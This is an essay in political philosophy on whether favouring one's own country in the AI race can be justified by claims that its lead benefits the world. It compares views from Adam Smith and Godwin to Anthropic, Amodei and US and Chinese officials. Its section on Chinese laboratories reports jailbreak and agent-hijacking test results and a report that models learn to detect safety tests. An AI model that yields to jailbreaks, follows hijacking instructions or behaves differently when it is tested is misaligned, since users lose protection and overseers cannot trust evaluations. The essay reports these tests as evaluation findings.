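# Justifying national partiality by its claimed benefits to the world

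## The argument and the ideas it uses

National partiality means giving the interests of one's own country or compatriots more weight than the equal interests of other people. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether this is permissible, and competition between countries to build advanced artificial intelligence has brought a particular defence of it into use. For example, an American engineer who trains large AI models might turn down jobs at laboratories in London and Toronto because she will work only for her own country's AI effort. She thinks the United States should build advanced AI first because that would be best for the world, including people in Britain, Canada and China, not because she thinks Americans matter more than anyone else.

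Heads of AI companies and government officials say similar things in public. Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Some country will lead in advanced AI.
2. The world does better if her country leads.
3. A person may do what is best for everyone.
4. Favouring her country helps it to lead.
5. So she may favour her country.

According to the convergence argument, favouring one's own country in AI is permissible because that country's lead is best for everyone. The argument works only if what helps one country also happens to help all the others.

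People often take one more step without stating it. The engineer concludes that she may favour her country, then comes to feel that she owes it her loyalty and that a colleague who leaves for Toronto has let it down. None of the five steps concerns loyalty, so that conclusion needs separate support.

### What the steps claim

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that the world does better if her country leads. "Better" must mean impartial benefit here, which counts the same whoever receives it, so curing an illness in Lagos adds as much as curing one in Ohio. If the engineer counted American gains double, she would be assuming the partiality she set out to justify.

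In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish this claim from a more familiar one. They examine the view that powerful states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the self-interested version of that view, a country should race if racing serves the country. On the moral version, if morality takes in people everywhere, a country ought to race only if its victory would be much better for the world. In support of the moral version, they suggest that liberal democracies may be substantially less likely to use an overwhelming advantage for bad ends, since they might mostly leave other states alone or might spread liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject both versions, and they concentrate on the self-interested one because it assumes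 less. The engineer has committed herself to the moral version, which is not established by evidence that an American lead would make Americans safer and richer.

The stakes depend on the size of the lead. An AI lead is a country's advantage in building and deploying the most capable AI systems. It may be a few months' head start, and it may grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes possible compounding effects that would turn a small early lead into a much larger one. The usual mechanism is that AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Most of this literature follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which refers to "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder would have to be able to keep its position indefinitely,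 and cautions that such an advantage may not be possible. If it is possible, it could turn relations between states from anarchy, in which no state stands above the rest, into hierarchy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). At most one party could win such a contest, and it might not be the United States.

An engineer who expects only a modest lead is making a claim about trade, medicine and influence in a world where other countries can still bargain and perhaps catch up. If she expects a decisive strategic advantage, her claim is about how one government would treat several billion people who could no longer resist it. Step 2 might be true in one case and false in the other, and people who use the argument do not always say which they mean.

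Step 3, that a person may do what is best for everyone, is usually harmless in everyday cases, but it leaves open what she may do to other people in the process. Step 4 covers only those ways of favouring a country that help it to lead in AI, which restricts the argument more than its users tend to notice. Training models for an American laboratory may qualify, but helping a flood victim in Louisiana instead of one in Bangladesh does not, however large the benefits of American AI turn out to be.

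The word "favour" also changes meaning between step 4 and the conclusion. In step 4 it means helping, which someone with no attachment to the United States could do equally well. In the conclusion, most listeners will take it to mean national partiality, giving extra weight to the interests of compatriots. But if the engineer helps her country only because and to the extent that this is best for everyone, she gives nobody's interests extra weight. To defend partiality, she would have to add that the habit of giving Americans extra weight is itself good for the world, which is a different claim and harder to support.

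### Permitted, required, owed

Nationalists hold that members of a nation are in many contexts "permitted or even required" to be partial to one another, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan puts it in *The Limits of National Partiality*. Being permitted to be partial is quite different from being required to be, and being required to be partial is different again from owing a debt of loyalty. The engineer's offer from Toronto shows how the three differ.

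Suppose first that partiality is permitted but not required. She may then go without wronging anyone, or stay without giving the Canadians grounds for complaint.

If partiality is required, leaving would be wrong. The convergence argument does not show that partiality is required, because step 3 contains the word "may". To show this, she would have to replace step 3 with the principle that a person *must* do what is best for everyone. That principle is far more demanding, and would govern how she uses her savings and weekends as well as her choice of employer. The resulting duty would also be owed to people in general, so her compatriots would have no better complaint about her departure than Brazilians would.

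Loyalty differs on this point because it is owed to someone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, at possible cost to oneself. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that a loyal person is one who refuses to follow when a competitor "appears and beckons". The encyclopedia entry finds this too narrow, since a friend who gets up at two in the morning to collect someone whose car has broken down is showing loyalty even though no competitor is involved. A lead in AI always involves a competitor, because it has to be a lead over someone. Loyalty would require the engineer to refuse Toronto even when her work there would do the world slightly more good. The permission does not require her to refuse, and the impartial requirement would oblige her to accept.

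The engineer's feeling of loyalty does not show that she owes it, either. The same entry points out that people can value an attachment that is not valuable, and that gangs and crime families have loyal members.

Writers on patriotism have faced the same difficulty. Marcia Baron and Stephen Nathanson each defend a moderate patriotism, a special concern for one's country that respects the claims of non-citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) asks whether they show that moderate patriotism is required or virtuous, or only that it is unobjectionable, and suggests that the stronger case may still need to be made. The same question applies to the convergence argument, with the added complication that the permission it gives depends on a forecast.

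### Whose reason it is

A special duty is a duty owed to particular people because of one's relation to them. Promises create special duties, and most people think that friendship and parenthood do too. A general duty, such as the duty to warn a stranger that her drink is poisoned, is owed to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* distinguishes special duties that rest on the relation itself from derivative ones, which hold only because looking after certain people is one's most effective way of serving everyone. William Paley defended attending to one's own family on derivative grounds, and Robert Goodin later did the same for duties to compatriots.

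Behind this division lies a distinction between two types of reason. The philosopher Thomas Nagel set it out in 1970, and Derek Parfit supplied the current names in 1984. An agent-neutral reason can be stated without referring back to the person who has it, and so holds for everyone. An agent-relative reason does refer back to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates both with a phone call. Let *p* be any person and *A* any action:

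- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The two principles differ only in whether *p* appears in the "if" clause. If the reason to call a friend is agent-neutral, the friendship is incidental, and there would be equal reason to make a call that cheered up a stranger just as much. If the reason is agent-relative, the friendship itself matters, and only a friend of the person called has that reason.

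The engineer's stated reason is that an American lead would be best for the world. This reason is agent-neutral, so if it is a good one, it is also a reason for an engineer in Shenzhen to help the Americans. "This is my country" is an agent-relative reason, and for the engineer in Shenzhen it is a reason to help China. Loyalty to a country seems to need an agent-relative reason, but the five steps supply only an agent-neutral one.

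### Smith and Godwin

In *Of the Order in Which Societies Are by Nature Recommended*, a chapter he added to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1790, Adam Smith argued that we love our country "for its own sake" and not as a part of the human race. He observed that France had perhaps nearly three times as many inhabitants as Great Britain, so from the standpoint of mankind French prosperity ought to matter much more than British. Yet nobody would think a British subject a good citizen for always preferring the prosperity of France. Smith concluded that love of country does not derive from love of mankind, and can even dispose people to act against it.

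Smith then explained why this might be no bad thing. He wrote that the wisdom that arranged human affections seems to have judged that mankind does best when each person attends mainly to the part of it within reach of his abilities and understanding. In his account, the benefit to the world explains why people have the sentiment, and the patriot need never think about it. The engineer gives that benefit as her own reason for siding with her country, so her attachment, unlike the patriot's, is open to challenge from evidence that the world does not benefit.

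The two arguments also differ in whom they favour. Smith's arrangement relies on everyone being partial to their own country, with the French attending to France and the British to Britain. The convergence argument favours the single country whose lead would be best, so anyone who accepts it has to conclude that well-meaning engineers elsewhere are working towards a worse outcome. Smith is hard to cite in support of that conclusion. He granted that France and England might have some reason to dread each other's naval and military power, but thought it beneath either of them to envy the other's agriculture, manufactures or sciences. He considered these improvements to the whole world, and wrote that each nation ought "to promote, instead of obstructing the excellence of its neighbours". Advanced AI fits both categories, since it is a military asset and an improvement in the sciences. Smith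 added that national hatreds seldom reach beyond neighbouring countries, and gave China and Japan as examples of places whose prosperity no one in Britain envied.

William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, allowed partiality much less room. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) he imagined a fire in the palace of Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, when Fénelon had just conceived the book that would improve thousands of readers. A rescuer can save either the archbishop or a servant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) recounts the version in which the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. In later editions the servant is a valet, who might be the rescuer's father, brother or benefactor. In every version, Godwin held that the rescuer should save Fénelon, because his life does more for the general good. He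 thought that the valet himself, if he had to choose, ought to choose to die. Godwin asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn the decisions of impartial truth?

He also argued that two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other. This assumes that the only good reason to prefer someone is that person's merit or usefulness, which defenders of agent-relative reasons deny. But his reasoning is much harder to reject when applied to the convergence argument, because the engineer has already agreed to argue from what is best for everyone. If her counterpart in Shenzhen says that a Chinese lead would be best for the world, at least one of them is mistaken.

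Godwin conceded that, while society provides for people so irregularly, there is something to be said for each man's looking after his own relations before strangers, in ordinary cases and with great caution. But he allowed this only as a way to get everyone provided for, so the pronoun "my" still adds no justification. In 1801 he publicly admitted errors in the book, and philosophers who now write about impartiality cite his position mostly to argue against it. He is still the best judge of the engineer's argument on its own terms, because he held that a person should do all the good in her power. If her five steps were sound, he would tell her that she must help her country, and would go further than she does. He would also tell her that this duty didn't depend on its being *her* country. Smith can explain her loyalty, but only as a love that was never based on the benefit to the world.

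The engineer therefore has three questions to answer. Is the benefit real, compared with the alternatives, for people both inside and outside the United States? If so, does it justify partiality, or only the help that an impartial person from any country would have the same reason to give? And if the benefit does not arrive, or another country is better placed to provide it, does she still owe her own country anything she would not owe Canada?

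## Who says their country's AI lead would serve the world

Some of the most prominent people in AI claim that the world will do better if the United States or its allies lead. Others want the same lead but claim only that Americans will do better, and a few make both claims in a single speech. The engineer can build her argument only on claims about the world, so she needs to know which claim each speaker makes and how the benefit would reach people outside the United States.

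### Two cases for racing

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, a country races to AGI when the main aim of its AI development is to get there before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The self-interested case for doing this rests on four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
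3. The country's own security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

The moral case changes only the third assumption, from what serves the country to what serves the world. It is easy to shift from one case to the other because a speaker can describe rapid progress, an enormous prize and a determined rival without saying who benefits.

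Supporters of racing often add that AGI could cure diseases, counteract ageing and speed up economic growth, so the world should want it sooner. They also argue that safety researchers learn more from more capable systems and could use them to help with the research. Both are benefits to the world as a whole, but neither depends on which country builds AGI first, so an engineer who cared about them could pursue them in another country, such as Canada.

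Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the self-interested case with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Whatever its rival does, each country scores higher by racing, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. (The two philosophers set this out as the racers' view, and dispute it.)

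Those scores measure what each country gets for itself. In the moral case, each outcome would have a single score, its value to everyone, and the two countries' aims would not conflict. In practice, people who make the moral case for an American lead judge the outcome impartially but predict that the Chinese government will not be impartial.

### Early versions

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses and senators often assumed that American companies were building technology that promoted American values, an outlook Leach calls AI nationalism. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was developing AI to reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted to promote AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. His concern extended beyond American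 interests, since open societies exist in many countries, but he did not claim that everyone would gain.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a forecast of the coming decade that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this captures the essence of the case for racing, and they note that the forecast has reportedly influenced US policy circles. The benefit Aschenbrenner claims is for the free world, which includes more than the United States but far less than all of humanity. In the passage they quote, he presents the authoritarian powers only as a threat and does not consider how their citizens would fare.

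Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was more hopeful in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from the same year. He expected powerful AI to greatly improve human welfare, and thought that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such AI before authoritarian states do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said much the same about democracy. On their view, people in authoritarian countries could benefit too, since their own countries might become democratic.

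### How the lead would help other people

The most detailed version of this argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that imagines two futures. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead because the United States has closed the gaps in its chip export controls and curbed "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies harvest the outputs of American models to imitate them. In the other, the United States has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems serve a fast-growing part of the world economy. Anthropic argues that if regimes that use AI for repression and military advantage lead frontier development, the transition to powerful AI is less likely to go well "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else". This is the moral case for an American lead, since it implies that Chinese citizens would benefit too.

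Anthropic argues that an American lead would benefit Chinese citizens, mainly by keeping the strongest AI tools out of the hands of authoritarian governments for longer. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, but powerful AI could do the work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that human officers could not manage alone, and to the surveillance technology that China exports to other autocrats.

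A lead sought because of military danger would protect a different group of people, mostly Americans and citizens of other democracies. In April 2026 Anthropic released to selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. A purely self-interested government would have the same reason to want the lead.

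Anthropic also expects a lead to make AI development safer. When laboratories in two countries are closely matched, each feels pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories already take less care. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a well-known method of bypassing models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

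If a lead does give developers time for safety work, the benefit is highly impartial, because a catastrophe caused by AI would not be confined to one country. But Anthropic says little about using the time that way. In the favourable future it describes, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules and norms of frontier AI, while American companies keep releasing much more capable models and their lead keeps growing. Someone who supports an American lead because it would let developers slow down needs a further reason to expect that they would do so.

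A lead might also serve the world by letting the leading country set the rules for AI. Anthropic believes that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use everywhere, including whose interests it serves. It also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing, and thinks talks with Chinese experts on AI safety have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. Everyone could gain from a safety agreement, but Anthropic expects the same leverage to work on trade, where a better deal for Americans may well be worse for the Chinese.

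Anthropic's argument also doesn't quite single out the engineer's own country, since its main claim is that democracies must lead. In its favourable future all the leading laboratories happen to be in the United States, but its argument about political systems applies just as well to Britain and Canada. If she relies on this argument, she has a reason not to work in Shenzhen, but so far none to turn down a job in London or Toronto.

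### A coalition that anyone could join

Amodei had already been thinking of a lead held by a group of countries. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, his company, Anthropic, said that democratic societies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to establish global military dominance. It added that governments would eventually need policies to ensure that everyone shares in the economic benefits.

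Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned this into a plan. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He therefore proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would also spread AI's economic benefits faster, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines, and work together to bring those benefits to developing countries. Democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join", he writes.

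This is the most impartial version of the claim these speakers offer, but it is also openly exclusive. Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside the coalition. People whose governments refuse to join would go without some of the benefits, though they may have had no say in the refusal. Even if the whole world never joins, he thinks the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. The plan is certain to exclude people early on, and he can only hope for the universal membership that would make up for it.

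Amodei says the world would benefit from a lead held by democracies that restrain themselves, and he does not take that restraint for granted. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the American government from buying bulk personal data for surveillance, and he would require coalition members to adopt similar safeguards. He also wants the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. So he supports slowing China down, but he does not support the freedom from domestic regulation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include in their definition of racing.

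### The American government's case

Amodei is impatient with people who treat AI as trade policy and aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". The American government has made much of its case in those terms.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three senior officials wrote that winning the AI race would bring a golden age of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security "for the American people". They expected breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing to raise all Americans' standard of living.

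In the plan, allies are both fellow winners and customers. The United States would export its AI, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", because those countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. The deals would have to meet American security requirements, but the buyers would not have to be democracies. Anthropic's reasoning might suggest that they should be. Foreigners could gain a lot, but their gains serve in the plan as a way to keep them on the American side, and the case for the lead is self-interested.

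Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, speaks differently abroad. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) offered Asia-Pacific ministers American technology as a way to "secure a peaceful future of shared prosperity". Six months later in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the United States wanted to share its AI because the technology could lead a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind".

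He said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms already lived outside the United States, but that developing countries were falling behind because they lacked money and technical skill. He announced new financing and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers to help public services use AI. Another programme would include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) ends by describing American AI as the gold standard that the country is sharing with its partners.

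Kratsios thinks the world benefits when people use the technology, so anything that delays its spread delays the benefit. He told the summit that a focus on safety and speculative risks isolates developing countries from the AI economy, and that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He criticised the "atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session later brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Amodei, by contrast, wants countries to coordinate their safety rules. Both men think an American lead would be good for the world, but they disagree about what the United States should do with it.

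Kratsios also urged the governments at the summit to adopt AI "on behalf of your own nation and your own people". This resembles Adam Smith's view that mankind benefits when each nation looks after itself. Smith's view, however, did not depend on one nation supplying the technology that all the others used.

Trump himself usually talks about the American AI lead without mentioning any benefit to the rest of the world. When he postponed an order on vetting AI models in May 2026, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his later statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

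### China's counterpart

The Chinese government also appeals to the good of the world. The governance plans it has issued since 2025 present AI as a public good for all countries, to be delivered through cooperation and shared technology. It has begun to build an institution around this idea. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

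Everyone can benefit from a public good whoever produces it, so calling AI a public good does not imply that the world does better if China leads. An engineer in Shenzhen who wanted to copy the American engineer's argument would have to add that China is the country most likely to share AI. The Chinese government expresses its interest in leading more clearly to its own officials. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), quotes Xi Jinping telling a Politburo session in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Like the White House, Beijing emphasises the national interest at home and shared benefits abroad.

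### Speakers who make both cases

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's distinction separates some of these statements cleanly, but several fall on both sides of it.

| Statement | Who benefits | Main route | Case for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The free world | Keeping authoritarian powers from a decisive advantage | Self-interested, for a group of countries |
| White House, July 2025 | Americans, then allies | Dominance in technology and standards | Self-interested |
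| Chhabra, December 2025 | Americans, and people who would live under democratic norms | Denying China advanced chips | Both |
| Kratsios, February 2026 | Partner countries and "all mankind" | Spreading American technology | Both |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies, and citizens of autocracies | Preventing repression, setting rules, gaining time | Both, mostly moral |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Coalition members, ideally everyone | A coalition that grows by admitting others | Both, mostly moral |
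| Chinese government, 2025–2026 | All countries | Cooperation and shared technology | Moral, but not a case for a lead |

The two cases can sit very close together. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called *The Future Is for Everyone* in which he stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic's paper on 2028, for all its concern for citizens of autocracies, also recommends the lead as a way for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.)

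Chhabra's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 is the clearest example. He said that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first", and that the military and intelligence advantages of AI "must be America's, not the CCP's". Yet he described the stakes for democratic values as perhaps the most important. He called the competition a contest between systems of government, not peoples, and counted Chinese entrepreneurs who cannot get the best AI among the victims of their own government.

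He can hold both views without contradiction as long as American security and the good of the world require the same things, as the convergence argument supposes. Putting American security "first" makes a difference only when the two conflict. Chhabra's own example was Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, which he presented as putting national security ahead of short-term profit. Someone who cared equally about everyone could also approve of that decision.

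But "first" could also mean ahead of the interests of other countries. Suppose Anthropic found a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep it secret so they could exploit it. If publishing the flaw would do more good overall, then under the moral case Anthropic should publish it. A company that puts American security first in this stronger sense would keep quiet, and it could not defend its silence by saying that America's lead is best for everyone.

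## Better than what: comparing a national lead with the alternatives

Most people who want the United States to lead in AI compare an American lead with a Chinese one, as the engineer does when she says that the world does better if her country leads. But a Chinese lead is only one possible outcome if the United States doesn't lead, and some of the others might be more likely or better. A national lead can look good or bad depending on the baseline, which is the alternative it is compared with.

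### Four baselines

People who defend a national lead usually compare it with a rival's lead. To do this, they have to predict how each government would behave if it were ahead, and which would treat the rest of the world better.

There may also be no clear leader. This is mostly the case in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, where American models are still a few months ahead but China puts its own to use faster. So in arguing for a lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic is largely comparing a big American lead with a small one.

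Countries might instead build advanced AI together. The United States could work with its allies alone or include China, which would be a very different project. Or everyone might develop AI more slowly, either by agreement or because governments imposed stricter rules at home. Researchers would then have more time to make the systems safe, but people with diseases that AI could help cure would wait longer for treatment.

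The engineer could believe without contradiction that an American lead is much better than a Chinese one, a little better than a close contest, and worse than a joint project. Step 2 of her argument would then be true if the alternative is a Chinese lead or a close contest, but false if it is a joint project.

### What "best for everyone" can mean

"Best for everyone" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it means that an American lead would leave nobody worse off than the alternative would, which is almost certainly false. The United States restricts chip exports to hold back Chinese laboratories, and this will hurt some of their employees and customers even if most people in China gain.

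The claim that a national lead is better for the world might mean that it is better in total. Suppose an American lead brought new medicines to six billion people but left a hundred million people in countries without advanced chips poorer than they would otherwise have been. If everyone's interests counted equally, the gains could easily outweigh the losses. But the hundred million would still have lost, so it would be odd to call the lead best for everyone.

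Often, though, people mean only that one country's lead would be better for the world than its rival's. Even if that is true, either lead might leave most people worse off than they are today. Tenants may prefer a 20% rent increase to a 50% one, but they would still rather have no increase.

Step 3 of the engineer's argument lets a person do what is *best* for everyone, which has to mean better than every available alternative, so it isn't enough to show that the American government would behave better than the Chinese one. She can argue that a national lead is best for the world in total without arguing that it is best for each person, but she must then explain to outsiders whether the benefits reach them.

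### A worked example

Even a correct ranking of the outcomes is not enough to decide whether to back one's own country, because backing it changes how likely each outcome is. Suppose, for example, that country A's lead would be worth 60 to the world, country B's lead 20, a shared project 80, and a catastrophe −100. The table gives the chance of each outcome in three cases.

| Outcome | Value to the world | No extra backing for A | Backing A makes the race worse | Backing A leaves the risk unchanged |
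|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | 60 | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| B leads | 20 | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Shared project | 80 | 25% | 12% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | −100 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| **Expected value** | | **39** | **27.6** | **42** |

The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance. Without extra backing for A, this is 24 + 5 + 20 − 10 = 39.

In the second case, A becomes more likely to lead and B less likely, as A's supporters wanted, and these changes together add 7 to the total. But a shared project is now about half as likely, which subtracts 10.4, and the greater risk of catastrophe subtracts another 8. The world is worse off by 11.4, although A's lead is still worth three times as much as B's.

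Someone who considered only which country would lead would miss this. If we ignore the shared project and the catastrophe, backing A raises the average value of the outcome from about 45 to 51, so it looks like an obvious improvement.

In the third case, backing A slightly lowers the chance of a shared project without raising the risk of catastrophe. The expected value rises to 42, so A's supporters are right to back it. The four outcomes have the same values in every case, and only the effect of backing A on their probabilities differs.

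Backing A is worthwhile only if it adds little to the risk of catastrophe. If backing A gives it a 55% chance of leading and B a 15% chance, the other 30% is divided between the shared project and catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe must then stay below about 11.7%, less than two percentage points above where it started. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, at −1,000, backing A could add no more than about 0.3 points to the risk. Many people who worry about advanced AI have human extinction in mind, so −1,000 may be closer to their view.

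One engineer changes these chances by a tiny amount, but the direction still matters. If she works on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, she may help her country lead while making catastrophe less likely. Helping a laboratory release models before anyone has tested them properly could do just as much for her country's lead while making catastrophe more likely.

### How carefully Chinese laboratories work

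The example assumes that A would be a much better leader than B. One reason to believe this about the United States and China is that American laboratories seem to be more careful. Of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories that Anthropic counted, only 3 had published any safety results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested models using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. NIST also reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their users' tasks. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing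 emails and ran malware.

Results from newer tests are more mixed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave a leading Chinese model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused to develop working exploits for software flaws when the testers didn't say they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Because Z.ai has released the model's weights, anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards.

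Chinese laboratories also differ from one another. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that, in tests by the company Neo Research, a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The 94% figure describes one model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories in general are doing now.

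Chinese officials have started to pay more attention to these risks. In February 2026 a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, extended its safety benchmark to cover the risks of the most advanced models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy later invited companies to register for assessments and planned to publicise the results. But AI Safety in China also describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

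American laboratories publish more, but that does not make them safe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading companies have fuller safety frameworks, but these still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

On balance, this evidence favours an American lead over a Chinese one. But most of it concerns whether a model will help a criminal, and a laboratory could train a model to refuse such requests without knowing how to control a system much more capable than its staff. The evidence also covers only the choice between the two leaders, so it gives no reason to prefer an American lead to slower development.

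### A future dominated by the Chinese government

If the lead grew into a decisive strategic advantage, the laboratories' current habits would matter less than the character of the government that held that advantage. Dominance by the Chinese Communist Party might last a very long time, and the party persecutes minorities, censors speech and imprisons critics.

Some of this might change. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear protests, and might tolerate more of them. Advanced AI could help planners avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward, when officials misled Mao about the harvests and tens of millions starved. So most people under such a government might live fairly comfortably. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure, and the freedom to complain isn't worth much if complaints can never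 change anything.

The stronger objection is that people would lose the means to discover they were wrong. Over the past few centuries, reformers have persuaded many societies to take the interests of slaves, women and religious minorities more seriously, often against the wishes of their rulers. Open societies allow this to continue, but one party with permanent control of the world could stop it. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and has become a lively democracy, which suggests that the problem is the mainland's system of government, not Chinese values.

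People who find this unconvincing mostly object that American institutions might not survive advanced AI either. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed workers who could strike and soldiers who could refuse orders, and machines could replace both. If one person ended up in control, that person's character might matter more than their country, and neither country reliably chooses kind leaders. Western traditions also include some harsh moral doctrines that a victorious government might preserve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar worry, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

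These doubts reduce the difference between an American lead and a Chinese one but don't eliminate it. The United States still has elections and independent courts, and China does not have a free press that could expose a leader's abuses. But the engineer's case depends on American institutions still restraining the government *after* it has gained an overwhelming advantage, and their record so far comes from a time when it had no such advantage.

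### Repression at home and aggression abroad

Supporters of an American lead often infer from the Chinese government's treatment of its own citizens that it threatens everyone else. That inference needs separate evidence, because a government that represses people at home may have no wish to rule foreigners. Democracy at home doesn't guarantee restraint abroad either. In the nineteenth century, Britain gave more of its men the vote while it was conquering large parts of Africa.

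A government's conduct abroad would be better evidence. Anthropic cites some examples, including China's hacking of governments and companies around the world and its export of surveillance technology to other autocracies. These acts show that the Chinese government is willing to harm people in other countries, but they fall well short of showing that it would try to dominate the world if it could. An impartial observer would also have to apply the same test to the United States, and count its wars and covert operations as well as its alliances.

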